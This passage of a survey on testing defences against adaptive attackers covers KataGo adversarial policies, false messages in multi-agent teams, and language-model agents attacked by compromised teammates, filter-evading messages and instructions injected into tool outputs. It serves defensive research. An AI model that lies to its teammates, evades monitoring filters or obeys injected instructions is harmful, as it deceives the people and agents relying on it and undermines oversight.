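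Standen and colleagues also changed L, which usually rewards any change in the victim's action, even a harmless one. One of their new versions pushes the victim towards the action it rates worst. The other pushes it towards every action, weighting each by how far the victim rates it below the best one.

Standen and colleagues tested their attack in 30 scenarios, covering grid navigation, a predator-prey game and the traffic junction, with two methods of communication. It did the most harm in half of the scenarios, where it improved on the other attacks by 42 per cent on average. In the rest, an older attack did at least as well. A defender who had tested against only one attack would therefore have overestimated the team's robustness in some scenarios. In the full version of the paper, they conclude that well-aimed attacks affect systems that would otherwise appear robust.

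Some teams did better under attack than without it. Standen and colleagues take this as a sign that they had overestimated how well the teams were trained. A false message can accidentally help a poorly trained agent if it pushes the agent away from a mistake. Poor training also weakens the attack, because the attacker relies on the victim's own estimates to decide which actions are bad. A small drop in return may therefore reflect poor training rather than robustness.

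### Newly trained attackers in Go

The most thorough test of defences against new attackers comes from the board game Go, in which players exchange no messages. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) introduced an attacker trained to beat KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program. The attacker could feed positions to KataGo's network and see the output, but could not see the weights. It won 97 per cent of its games against KataGo by luring it into forming a large ring of stones and then capturing the ring. The attacker was otherwise a weak player and lost even to amateurs.

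*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences for the Go program KataGo. KataGo's developer had already put the first in place by adding positions from the known attacks to the program's training. For the second, Tseng and colleagues trained an attacker and a defender in turn for nine rounds. For the third, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up its representation of the board from small neighbourhoods, with a transformer, in case the convolutional design caused the weakness.

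All three defences largely stopped the original attacker, but new attackers defeated them. The table shows how many positions the defender's search examined per move and the attacker's training computation as a share of the defender's.

| Defence | New attack | Positions searched | Attacker's computation | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known positions | Larger ring | 4,096 | 9% | 75% |
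| Known positions | Larger ring | 65,536 | 9% | 56% |
| Known positions (earlier version) | Gift of two stones | 512 | 6% | 91% |
| Nine rounds | Last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 26% | 42% |
| Nine rounds | Separately trained attacker | 512 | 5% | 81% |
| Transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 467% | 78% |

The last attacker's share is large because the transformer program trained only briefly. Adapting the original attacker to the program took less computation than training the program did.

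The attacker's starting point in training affected which weaknesses it found. Most of the new attackers started from a version that could already carry out the ring attack, and they found new variations on it. The gift attack came from an early version that had not yet learned to make rings. It leads KataGo to give away two stones in a position where the rules then forbid it to recapture. A tester who had only adapted the old attacker might never have found this weakness.

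Tseng and colleagues also played the attackers and defenders from all nine rounds against each other. Each side could generally beat its opponents from earlier rounds, so the race did not cycle like the one between filters A and B. Both sides kept improving, yet the final defender was still vulnerable, so a defence that beats every earlier attack can still fail against the next one.

The same matches showed that some results were misleading. The attackers from rounds 5, 6 and 8 did poorly against the defenders they had trained against, so researchers who stopped after any of those rounds could have reported success. But the ninth attacker, which trained for longer, beat all the defenders. Tseng and colleagues conclude that the earlier attackers had got stuck in training, and that the defenders from those rounds were no more robust than the last defender.

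The result also depended on how much the defender searched. The separately trained attacker that won 81 per cent of its games when the defender searched 512 positions won only 4 per cent when the defender searched 4,096. The ninth attacker still won 59 per cent at 4,096 positions. The final defender was also weaker at ordinary play, losing 66 per cent of its games to the undefended version of KataGo from which its training had started.

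Go should be an easier setting for robustness than most, because the programs play far better than people, the attacker can only make legal moves, and nothing on the board is hidden. A team that depends on messages, by contrast, has to act on information it can't check. However, win rates in Go do not predict how much damage false messages would do, because the Go attacker is the defender's only opponent, while a malicious agent is one member of a team.

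A robustness figure measured against an old attacker may not hold against a new one. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) combined convolutional and transformer layers in one network. This lowered the original ring attacker's probability of success from 70 to 24 per cent in 24 games. They do not report training an attacker against the new network. KataGo's first defence never lost to the original attacker, but a new attacker then beat it in three games out of four. Work on KataGo's blind spots was still going on in 2025, according to its *Extra Networks* page.

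### Testing each side alone and then together

An attack can also look weak because nobody has tuned its settings. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues tested two attacks, BAGS and HSJA, on image classifiers. Each alters an image step by step, using only the label the classifier returns. The researchers first ran both attacks with default settings, then used reinforcement learning to tune them against each defence. An attack succeeded if the altered image fooled the classifier while staying close enough to the original.

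| Defence | BAGS, default | BAGS, tuned | HSJA, default | HSJA, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Blacklight, an existing defence | 0% | 98% | 15% | 78% |
| Their own defence, fixed rule | 0% | 93% | 7% | 85% |
| Their own defence, learned and then frozen | 0% | 30% | 0% | 2% |

Someone who tested only with default BAGS would have concluded that an undefended classifier was 95 per cent robust. The three defences also look almost equally good in the default results, although only the learned one offers much protection against the tuned attacks.

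When both sides learned at once, BAGS did worse than it had against the frozen defence, but HSJA did better, with its success rate rising from 2 per cent to as much as 23 per cent. So neither test is always harsher. A defence that keeps changing can stop the attacker from finding a best response, but it can also become weaker.

A frozen test suits a defence that will not change after deployment. A defence that keeps learning while in use also needs a joint test, and the result should come from the settings that favour the attacker.

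A measured robustness figure also depends on the cut-off for success. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues say that their limit on how far an image may change is arbitrary and that moving it can greatly alter the success rate, so they also report the average size of the change. They stopped each attack after 5,000 queries, although the changes were still getting smaller beyond that point. Some of the failed attacks might have succeeded with more queries.

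### A protocol for testing a team

These results suggest how to test a defence against false messages:

1. Freeze the defence. If it is a mixture, draw a policy from it for each episode without showing the attacker the draw.
2. Train several new attackers, using different methods and starting points, and let them take over each member of the team in turn. State what each attacker knows, what it may change and how much training it gets.
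3. Check that the attackers are competent. They should do more harm than random noise, and they should come close to the worst case against a simple defence for which it is known.
4. Report the lowest return that any attacker achieved.
5. Report the return without an attack, and the return of a team trained to work without messages.
6. Test every stored attack against every stored defence.

Reporting the lowest return across several attackers matters because training does not reliably find the strongest attack. Suppose that each attacker has a 30 per cent chance of finding an attack that lowers the return to 3, and otherwise finds one that lowers it only to 6. The average return over many attackers is 5.1, well above the true worst case of 3. With five independently trained attackers, the chance that at least one finds the stronger attack is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83 per cent.

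Picking the lowest of several noisy results introduces an error in the other direction. In the earlier junction example, an average over 16 episodes was typically off by about 0.75 points. If five attackers are equally harmful and each gets 16 episodes, the lowest of the five averages will be about 0.9 points too low on average. Picking the worst attacker from one set of episodes and measuring its damage on a new set avoids this error.

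The return without messages shows whether communication is still worth having. Suppose a team earns 10 points when nobody attacks, 5 under the worst attack found, and 4 if it trains without messages. It seems to keep half its performance under attack, but the share of the benefit of communication that survives is only

(5 − 4) / (10 − 4) = 17 per cent.

If the return under attack were below 4, the team would do better to switch off its radios whenever it expected an attack. Sun and colleagues' undefended agents sometimes fell below this level.

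A curve of return against the attacker's training budget is more useful than a result at a single budget, because it shows how the damage grows with the attacker's effort. If the return is still falling when training ends, the reported figure is probably too high. Tseng and colleagues use this idea to define robustness as the least computation that any training method needs to produce an attacker with a stated success rate. Experiments can only give an upper bound on this minimum, because a method that needs less computation may exist. For a team, the equivalent would be the least computation needed to push the return below a stated level.

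Testers can supplement trained attackers with different kinds of search. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, which looks for varied situations in which agents blunder, without training an attacker or using gradients. In work on language models, *Agent Collectives Should Not Detect Their Own Imposters* (2026) argues that testers need attacks that evolve to expose brittle detectors.

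All this testing takes a lot of computation. Timbers and colleagues used 68 specialised processors for a day to train an attacker in a large game, and the attackers in Tseng and colleagues' nine rounds took 18 times as much computation as the defenders. Small simulated teams need far less, so computation is unlikely to be the main obstacle to testing most of the message defences described so far.

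### Attacks that no test includes

The computation needed to find an attack is a poor guide to how hard the attack is to use, because once it is published, others can copy it with almost no effort. A human expert reproduced several of Tseng and colleagues' attacks by hand, and the original ring attacker won 2.5 per cent of its games against the transformer program without having trained against it.

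A test can also underestimate how robust a particular deployment is. It gives the attacker a frozen copy of the defence and as many practice episodes as the budget allows, which a real attacker may not have. The result is an estimate of the worst case, and we can infer little from it about how likely that case is.

An attack can succeed in a simulator but fail in practice. Timbers and colleagues trained an attacker that beat a strong Go program, but only because the software counted stones that human players would normally have agreed to remove as dead.

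The more dangerous error is to leave out something that a real attacker can do. In Xue and colleagues' model, malicious agents move normally and never coordinate their lies, so training within that model cannot show what happens when they move abnormally or lie together. Reinforcement learning can tune the options that researchers give an attacker, but Tsingenopoulos and colleagues note that nobody can yet automate the invention of new ones. When their learned defence initially resisted the tuned attacks, they also let the attackers transform images to hide the similarity between successive queries. The 30 per cent success rate against that defence includes the effect of these transformations.

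## Does the same race arise when agents exchange text?

A similar race seems to arise when agents exchange text, but testing a defence against every possible attack is even harder, because an attacker that writes sentences has far more options than one that adds a vector to a message. In teams of language models, filters that catch an agent that lies crudely are much less effective against one designed to evade them. Models trained against an evolving attacker also resist attacks better than models trained against a fixed one. However, most of these training experiments deal with text from users or tools, and few involve a malicious teammate.

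### What changes when messages are sentences

*Defending LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems Against Cooperative Attacks with Sentence-Level Rectification* (2026) describes a malicious agent in almost the same terms as the message policies of Xue and colleagues. Agent k sends

r_k = π_adv(q, M_k, O_k),

where q is the question the team has to answer, M_k is what the agent remembers, and O_k is the latest round of answers from its neighbours. The attacker wants the team to settle on a wrong answer that it picked in advance. It writes the whole message itself, whereas Xue and colleagues' attacker adds a vector δ to an honest one.

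Sun and colleagues' objection to limits on the size of a change also applies to text, since "All tests passed" and "No tests passed" differ by one word. Two honest agents may also give the same answer in different words. Many text filters therefore compare embeddings, vectors that a neural network computes so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors, but as with SecMAS, similar messages aren't necessarily accurate.

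False claims are also easier to produce when agents exchange text. Xue and colleagues' attacker had to learn which messages did harm. A language model does not need this training because it already writes fluently and can argue for a false answer much as it would for a true one. *TAMAS* (2025), a benchmark of attacks on teams of language models, includes an agent that sends inconsistent or nonsensical text, and notes that this is easier to detect than persuasion. A defence that works against this agent may therefore still fail against one that lies persuasively.

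The largest difference is that a message can carry an instruction. At the junction, a false report could only change what a car expected to find on the road. A language model receives facts and commands in the same stream of text, so it may obey a sentence it should have treated as information. In indirect prompt injection, an attacker plants such a sentence in a web page or email that the model reads during a task.

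*AgentSys* (2026) restricts what agents can pass on. The parent agent doesn't see outside text and receives only answers in a fixed set of checked fields. For example, a helper that looks up a flight might return just a date and a price. These fields resemble the fixed vocabulary of the cars at the junction. They keep instructions out of the price field but don't prevent a wrong price. Attackers that knew about the restriction had limited success against it. *AgentSys* also cites recent studies in which defences against prompt injection and similar attacks often failed once the attacker adapted.

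### Teams with a compromised member

*When Embedding-Based Defenses Fail* (Zhang, Zheng and Chen, 2026) contains the closest counterpart to the frozen-filter experiment. Teams of agents discuss a question over several rounds, with a compromised member arguing for a wrong answer, and then take a majority vote. The researchers tested two existing filters, G-Safeguard and GUARDIAN, which look for messages whose embeddings stand out. They used one obvious attacker of the kind found in earlier tests and three that they designed to get past such filters. The table shows the percentage of multiple-choice questions that teams built on a small Llama model answered correctly.

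| Defence | No attack | Obvious attacker | Average over three adapted attackers | Lowest of the four attacked results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.0 | 21.4 | 38.8 | 21.4 |
| G-Safeguard | 68.0 | 42.4 | 39.3 | 30.2 |
| GUARDIAN | 67.0 | 34.2 | 32.6 | 30.2 |
| Confidence scores | 68.0 | 62.4 | 52.7 | 46.8 |

G-Safeguard doubles the team's accuracy against the obvious attacker but adds only half a point against the adapted ones. Against the adapted attackers, the team does worse with GUARDIAN than with no filter. Still, both filters raise the team's lowest accuracy from 21.4 to 30.2, because the attackers that get past them do less harm than the obvious attacker does to an undefended team. Mitchell and colleagues' omniscient attacker faced a similar trade-off between doing harm and avoiding detection.

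The last row is Zhang and colleagues' own defence, which measures how sure a model was of its words. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing each from a list of probabilities. The entropy of that choice is

H = −Σ p(v) log p(v),

summed over every token v it could have chosen. If two tokens are equally likely, H is 0.69, and if one of them has a probability of 99 per cent, H is 0.06. The defence averages the highest values of H in a message and turns the result into a confidence score. It then either withholds messages with low scores or shows the score to the other agents and tells them to discount uncertain messages.

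This defence did better than both filters on all three models and all three sets of questions in the main comparison. But the three adapted attackers targeted embeddings, not the confidence scores this defence uses, and an attacker adapted to those scores might do more damage. The defender also needs access to the token probabilities of every agent, including the compromised one.

Conversation creates another problem because honest agents repeat what they have read. One score measures how well confidence separates malicious agents from honest ones, with 0.5 presumably equivalent to guessing. Without early filtering, this score fell from 0.83 in the first round to 0.55 in the third. With early filtering, it was still 0.75. The attack succeeded 16 per cent of the time in a sparsely connected team and 48 per cent when every agent could read every other. This spread complicates defences like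 AME, which assume a limit on the number of false messages.

*AdvEvo-MARL* trains the team instead of filtering its messages. Its attackers first learn from about 4,000 examples of harmful prompts, because untrained attackers would give the defenders little practice. Attackers and defenders then learn at the same time. The attackers rewrite prompts to make the team produce harmful answers, and the defenders earn rewards for safe answers and for completing their tasks.

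One test makes a randomly chosen team member malicious by altering its instructions. The next table covers teams of three built on a 7-billion-parameter model. The first number in each cell is the percentage of cases in which the team gave a harmful final answer, and the second is the percentage of agents that behaved unsafely at any point.

| Team structure | No defence | Each agent checks its input | Separate inspector | AdvEvo-MARL |
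|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 21.8 / 40.4 | 4.0 / 9.2 | 2.0 / 2.7 | 1.0 / 19.1 |
| Tree | 16.8 / 27.0 | 38.6 / 51.5 | 8.9 / 12.9 | 6.9 / 24.4 |
| Fully connected | 33.7 / 43.1 | 0 / 22.3 | 3.0 / 17.8 | 0 / 2.6 |

AdvEvo-MARL's final answers are at least as safe as those of the other teams, but its advantage over the inspector is small. Judging by the percentages, the test seems to have had about 100 cases, so the difference in the chain may be a single answer. In the chain and the tree, more agents misbehaved before the final answer with AdvEvo-MARL than with the inspector. That misbehavior would also matter in a team whose members can act before the final answer, for example by deleting files.

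Another test adds harmful text to messages between agents. On mathematics questions in the fully connected team, training lowered the rate of harmful answers from 33.3 to 3.3 per cent, compared with 5.0 per cent for the inspector. Yet 45 per cent of the trained agents behaved unsafely at some point.

The attackers used in training wrote prompts, so the good results against a malicious member suggest that some robustness carries over to a different kind of attack. But the test attacks came from existing methods and did not learn, and nobody trained a new attacker against the finished team. The results therefore don't show whether such an attacker could defeat the team, the question the frozen-filter experiment was designed to answer.

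### Two meanings of "adaptive"

Studies of language models often call an attacker adaptive if it rewrites its text after seeing how the defender responded. Such an attacker may still follow a frozen policy, just as a chess program with fixed weights responds to its opponent's moves without learning from its losses. In that case, it is not adaptive in the stricter sense, which requires retraining.

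Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *CoopGuard*, illustrate how wide the difference can be. Their defender is a team of four language-model agents, but the attacks come from a user who makes repeated harmful requests. One agent stalls, another offers decoys, a third collects evidence and the last coordinates them. The stalling agent adds up suspicion over successive requests,

S_t = σ( Σ_k λ^(t−k) F(x_k) ),

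where F(x_k) is how suspicious request k looks, λ makes recent requests count more, and σ squeezes the total into a fixed range.

The benchmark contains 5,200 requests in sequences that become more evasive. CoopGuard lets through 1.1 per cent of these attacks when it protects GPT-5, compared with 3.0 for the best of five rival defences. Its lead is smaller with Gemini 2.5 Pro (2.6 against 2.8 per cent) and DeepSeek-V3 (6.0 against 6.8). However, the sequences are fixed in advance, so the benchmark cannot test whether a decoy would mislead an attacker into wasting its next attempt, as it is supposed to.

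### Training both sides together

*Co-Evolution in Agentic Systems* (Zong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) surveys methods in which two or more parts of a system adapt, each changing the conditions for the others. Several of these methods train language models to refuse harmful requests. In Self-RedTeam, one model plays both attacker and defender. TriPlay-RL also trains the evaluator that judges whether answers are safe. CHASE drops preset attack templates so that its defender can cope with unfamiliar attacks. All three work with prompts to a model, not messages between teammates. Another method, ARLAS, hides instructions in the text that tools return.

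*CoER* (September 2026) also concerns text from tools. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues train one agent to carry out tasks such as shopping and banking while an attacker plants instructions in what the agent's tools return. The attacker can try several times during a task and see how the agent reacted to earlier attempts.

The agent gets a reward of 1 for finishing the task safely, −0.2 for staying safe without finishing, and −1 if the attack succeeds. The attacker gets 1 for a successful attack and 0.05 for a failed attack that is properly formatted. The game is not zero-sum, because the attacker's reward for a failed attack doesn't depend on whether the agent finishes its task.

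The attacker first learns to imitate successful attacks by stronger models. The attacker and defender then train with PPO against a mix of current and past opponents. Finally, saved attackers attack two stronger models, and the defender imitates how those models behaved when they finished their tasks safely. The table shows results for 1,187 attacked tasks, averaged over three evaluation runs. The test attacker revises its attempts during a task, but its weights are frozen.

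| Training of the defender | Attacks that succeed | Tasks finished safely |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.3% | 39.6% |
| Against fixed attacks | 31.0% | 46.7% |
| With a learning attacker, no past opponents | 28.1% | 52.9% |
| With a learning attacker and past opponents | 25.8% | 54.8% |
| The same, followed by imitation | 0.2% | 76.2% |

Training against a learning attacker works better than training against fixed attacks, but a quarter of attacks still get through. Almost all of the remaining improvement comes from imitation.

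Zhang and colleagues also tested whether both sides need to train against past opponents. Before the imitation stage, the share of tasks finished safely was 51.7 per cent when neither side trained against past opponents, 52.2 when only the defender did, 52.7 when only the attacker did, and 54.1 when both did. These figures are weak evidence because they come from a single run, and sampling error alone is about 1.4 points with this many tasks. The effect on the attacker is clearer. Against the untrained model, the attacker succeeded 58.2 per cent of the time when only the defender had trained against past opponents, 63.1 when only the attacker had, and 65.7 when both had.

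A two-by-two experiment varied the defender's starting point and the demonstrations it imitated, to separate their effects. All four cells used the same stronger models and the same number of demonstrations. Each cell shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded.

| Starting model | Demonstrations under fixed attacks | Demonstrations under saved attackers |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 15.0 | 6.0 |
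| Trained with a learning attacker | 9.0 | 0.25 |

The better demonstrations alone lower the rate by 9 points and the better starting model alone by 6. Together they lower it by almost 15, so each contributes something the other doesn't. Imitation under fixed attacks, starting from the original model (the top-left cell), lowered the rate to 15 per cent, while training both sides without imitation left it at about 26. In another comparison, attacks succeeded only 0.4 and 5.1 per cent of the time against the two models that the defender imitated. Much of CoER's robustness may therefore come from copying models that were already hard to attack.

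CoER includes a test that R-MACRL lacks, in which Zhang and colleagues froze the finished defender and kept training an attacker against it. At its best, this attacker succeeded in 0.59 per cent of the cases where it had a chance to act. The low rate is a good sign for the defence, but an attacker that almost never succeeds has little to learn from. The same problem may explain why Timbers and colleagues' attacker failed against the later chess programs.

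Other results suggest that the true worst case is higher. When four saved attackers had two attempts each, at least one attempt succeeded on 5 per cent of tasks. On AgentLAB, an outside benchmark in which GPT-5.4 supplies the attacks, the imitation stage lowered the attack success rate only from 15.8 to 14.1 per cent, although it had nearly eliminated successful attacks in CoER's own test. Imitation helped a great deal on three other outside benchmarks. CoER's attacker and defender started from the same base model, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a different kind of attacker might find weaknesses that theirs missed.

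### When the attacker writes the whole task

*AgentSafeEvo* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, October 2026) gives the attacker more control by letting it write the user's request, the tool descriptions and the text the tools return. The defender tries each task several times, and each attempt receives 1 or −1 for safety and 1 or −1 for usefulness. The attacker's reward is the negative of the defender's average score, which makes the rewards zero-sum.

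The most harmful task is not always the best one to learn from. Suppose the defender scores −2 on all four attempts at one task, and at another it scores 2 twice and −2 twice. The attacker earns 2 for the first task and 0 for the second. But the training algorithm compares a defender's attempts at the same task with each other, so it learns nothing when every attempt gets the same score. Wang and colleagues therefore give task i the weight

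w_i = 1 + λ (s_i − s̄) / max_j | s_j − s̄ |,

where s_i is the standard deviation of the defender's scores on the task and s̄ is the average of these deviations over a group of tasks. In the example, s_i is 0 for the first task and 2 for the second, so the weights are 1 − λ and 1 + λ. The attacker's updates use the same weights. This may make it a better training partner, but it also means the attacker learns less from tasks that defeat the defender every time, so it isn't simply searching for the worst case.

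On a fixed safety benchmark, attacks succeeded 49.1 per cent of the time against the original model. Training against a frozen attacker lowered this to 31.0 per cent, letting the attacker learn lowered it to 22.9, and adding the weights lowered it to 17.8. The drop from 31.0 to 22.9 is direct evidence that training against a learning attacker helps, because both attackers wrote new tasks throughout training and differed only in whether they learned.

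Wang and colleagues also played attackers and defenders from different stages against each other, using 100 starting points held out of training. Later attackers did better against every defender, and later defenders did better against every attacker, so there was no sign of a cycle. Against the original model, the first attacker succeeded 55.8 per cent of the time and the last attacker 92.6 per cent. The last attacker still succeeded 49.8 per cent of the time against the final defender. As in Go, both sides kept improving but the final defender remained vulnerable. The benchmark figure of 17.8 per cent is much more favourable, although an attacker that can write the entire task is also much more powerful than a lying teammate. Wang and colleagues leave messages between agents and the delegation of tasks for future work.

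### Does any of this training look for an equilibrium?

CoER and AgentSafeEvo do not compute an equilibrium. CoER's mixture of past opponents resembles fictitious play, but CoER sets the mixing probabilities without solving a restricted game. *AdvEvo-MARL* states a max-min objective but updates both sides together, and its defenders also earn rewards for useful work without reducing the attackers' rewards. Zong and colleagues see co-evolution as a possible route to open-ended improvement, which, unlike an equilibrium, has no fixed endpoint.

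*MAGIC* (2026), which deals with prompts to a single model, does define an equilibrium as its target. The attacker chooses a prompt y_A, and the defender reads it before choosing an answer y_D. In a subgame-perfect equilibrium, the defender must give a best answer to every possible prompt,

π_D(· | y_A) maximises E[ r_D(y_A, y_D) ] for all y_A,

including prompts that the attacker would never choose. If every prompt has some safe answer, such as a refusal, a defender that reaches this equilibrium is safe against all of them. Wang and colleagues describe the training itself as alternating between the two models, which does not guarantee that they get there.

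In the invented game of filters and attacks, a defender that could identify the attack before choosing a filter would use A against a and B against b. The attacker would then choose b, the team would earn 8 instead of 6, and the defender wouldn't need to randomise. A model that answers a harmful prompt is in roughly this position, because the prompt often contains everything the model needs to know. But an agent that reads "All tests passed" from a teammate can't tell from the message whether the teammate is honest, since a malicious agent can send the same sentence. MAGIC's guarantee therefore doesn't carry over to messages whose truth the receiver can't check.

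*Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) relies on a similar simplification. The defender's best answer to a given prompt doesn't depend on how often the attacker sends that prompt, so the problem splits into separate problems, one for each prompt. If the model could store a separate probability for every possible answer, each problem would have exactly one solution, and the Nash equilibrium would be unique. The method estimates it from pairs of answers by minimising

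−log σ( β log [ π(y_w | x) π_ref(y_l | x) / ( π_ref(y_w | x) π(y_l | x) ) ] ).

Here x is the prompt, y_w is the better answer, y_l is the worse one, and π_ref is a reference model. The loss falls when training raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one, compared with the reference model. The attacker has its own loss.

Training a neural network to handle one prompt can change its answers to others, because it does not store its answers separately. If the race between two such models cycles, forgetting may be the cause, even when the game itself has no cycle. CoER keeps old attackers partly to prevent forgetting.

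*Evolving Diverse Red-team Language Models in Multi-round Multi-agent Games* (2023) describes an older method that is closer to PSRO. It builds populations of attacking and defending policies for a dialogue game, then uses equilibrium solvers and fictitious play to find strong mixtures of them. It also measures how varied the attacks are, to keep the population from shrinking to a few similar ones. However, the attacker is the other party in the dialogue, not a member of the defender's team.

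The closest match to a malicious teammate is the party game Werewolf, in which hidden enemies join the group's discussion and try to mislead it before a vote. *Learning Strategic Language Agents in the Werewolf Game* (2025) replaces the unlimited choice of sentences with a finite set of discussion strategies, then approximately solves this smaller game using counterfactual regret minimisation. After each practice game, this method calculates how much better each alternative would have done in the same situation, and chooses alternatives with high accumulated regret more often. For example, if a player lost 1 point by accusing someone and would have gained 1 by staying silent, its regret for not staying silent is 2.

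Like a restricted equilibrium, the solution covers only the strategies in the finite set, so an enemy that argues in some other way could do better than the solution predicts. The usual convergence proof for regret minimisation also assumes two players with opposed interests. Werewolf has several players on each side, and the honest ones cannot share what they know without their enemies hearing it.

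The table shows whose text the attacker controls in each study and how the study deals with equilibrium.

| Study | Text the attacker controls | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, on embedding filters | A teammate's messages | None, attacks designed by hand |
| *AdvEvo-MARL* | Prompts in training; a teammate, altered messages and user text in tests | Stated as a goal, not computed |
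| CoER | Tool outputs | None, trains against current and past opponents |
| AgentSafeEvo | User requests, tool descriptions and tool outputs | None, trains both sides together |
| CoopGuard | User requests | None, attacks from a fixed dataset |
| *MAGIC* | Prompts | Defined as a target, alternating training |
| *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* | Prompts | Estimated through the two losses |
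| *Evolving Diverse Red-team Language Models in Multi-round Multi-agent Games* | One side of a dialogue | Approximated over populations |
| *Learning Strategic Language Agents in the Werewolf Game* | Hidden enemies' part in a discussion | Approximated in a simplified game |
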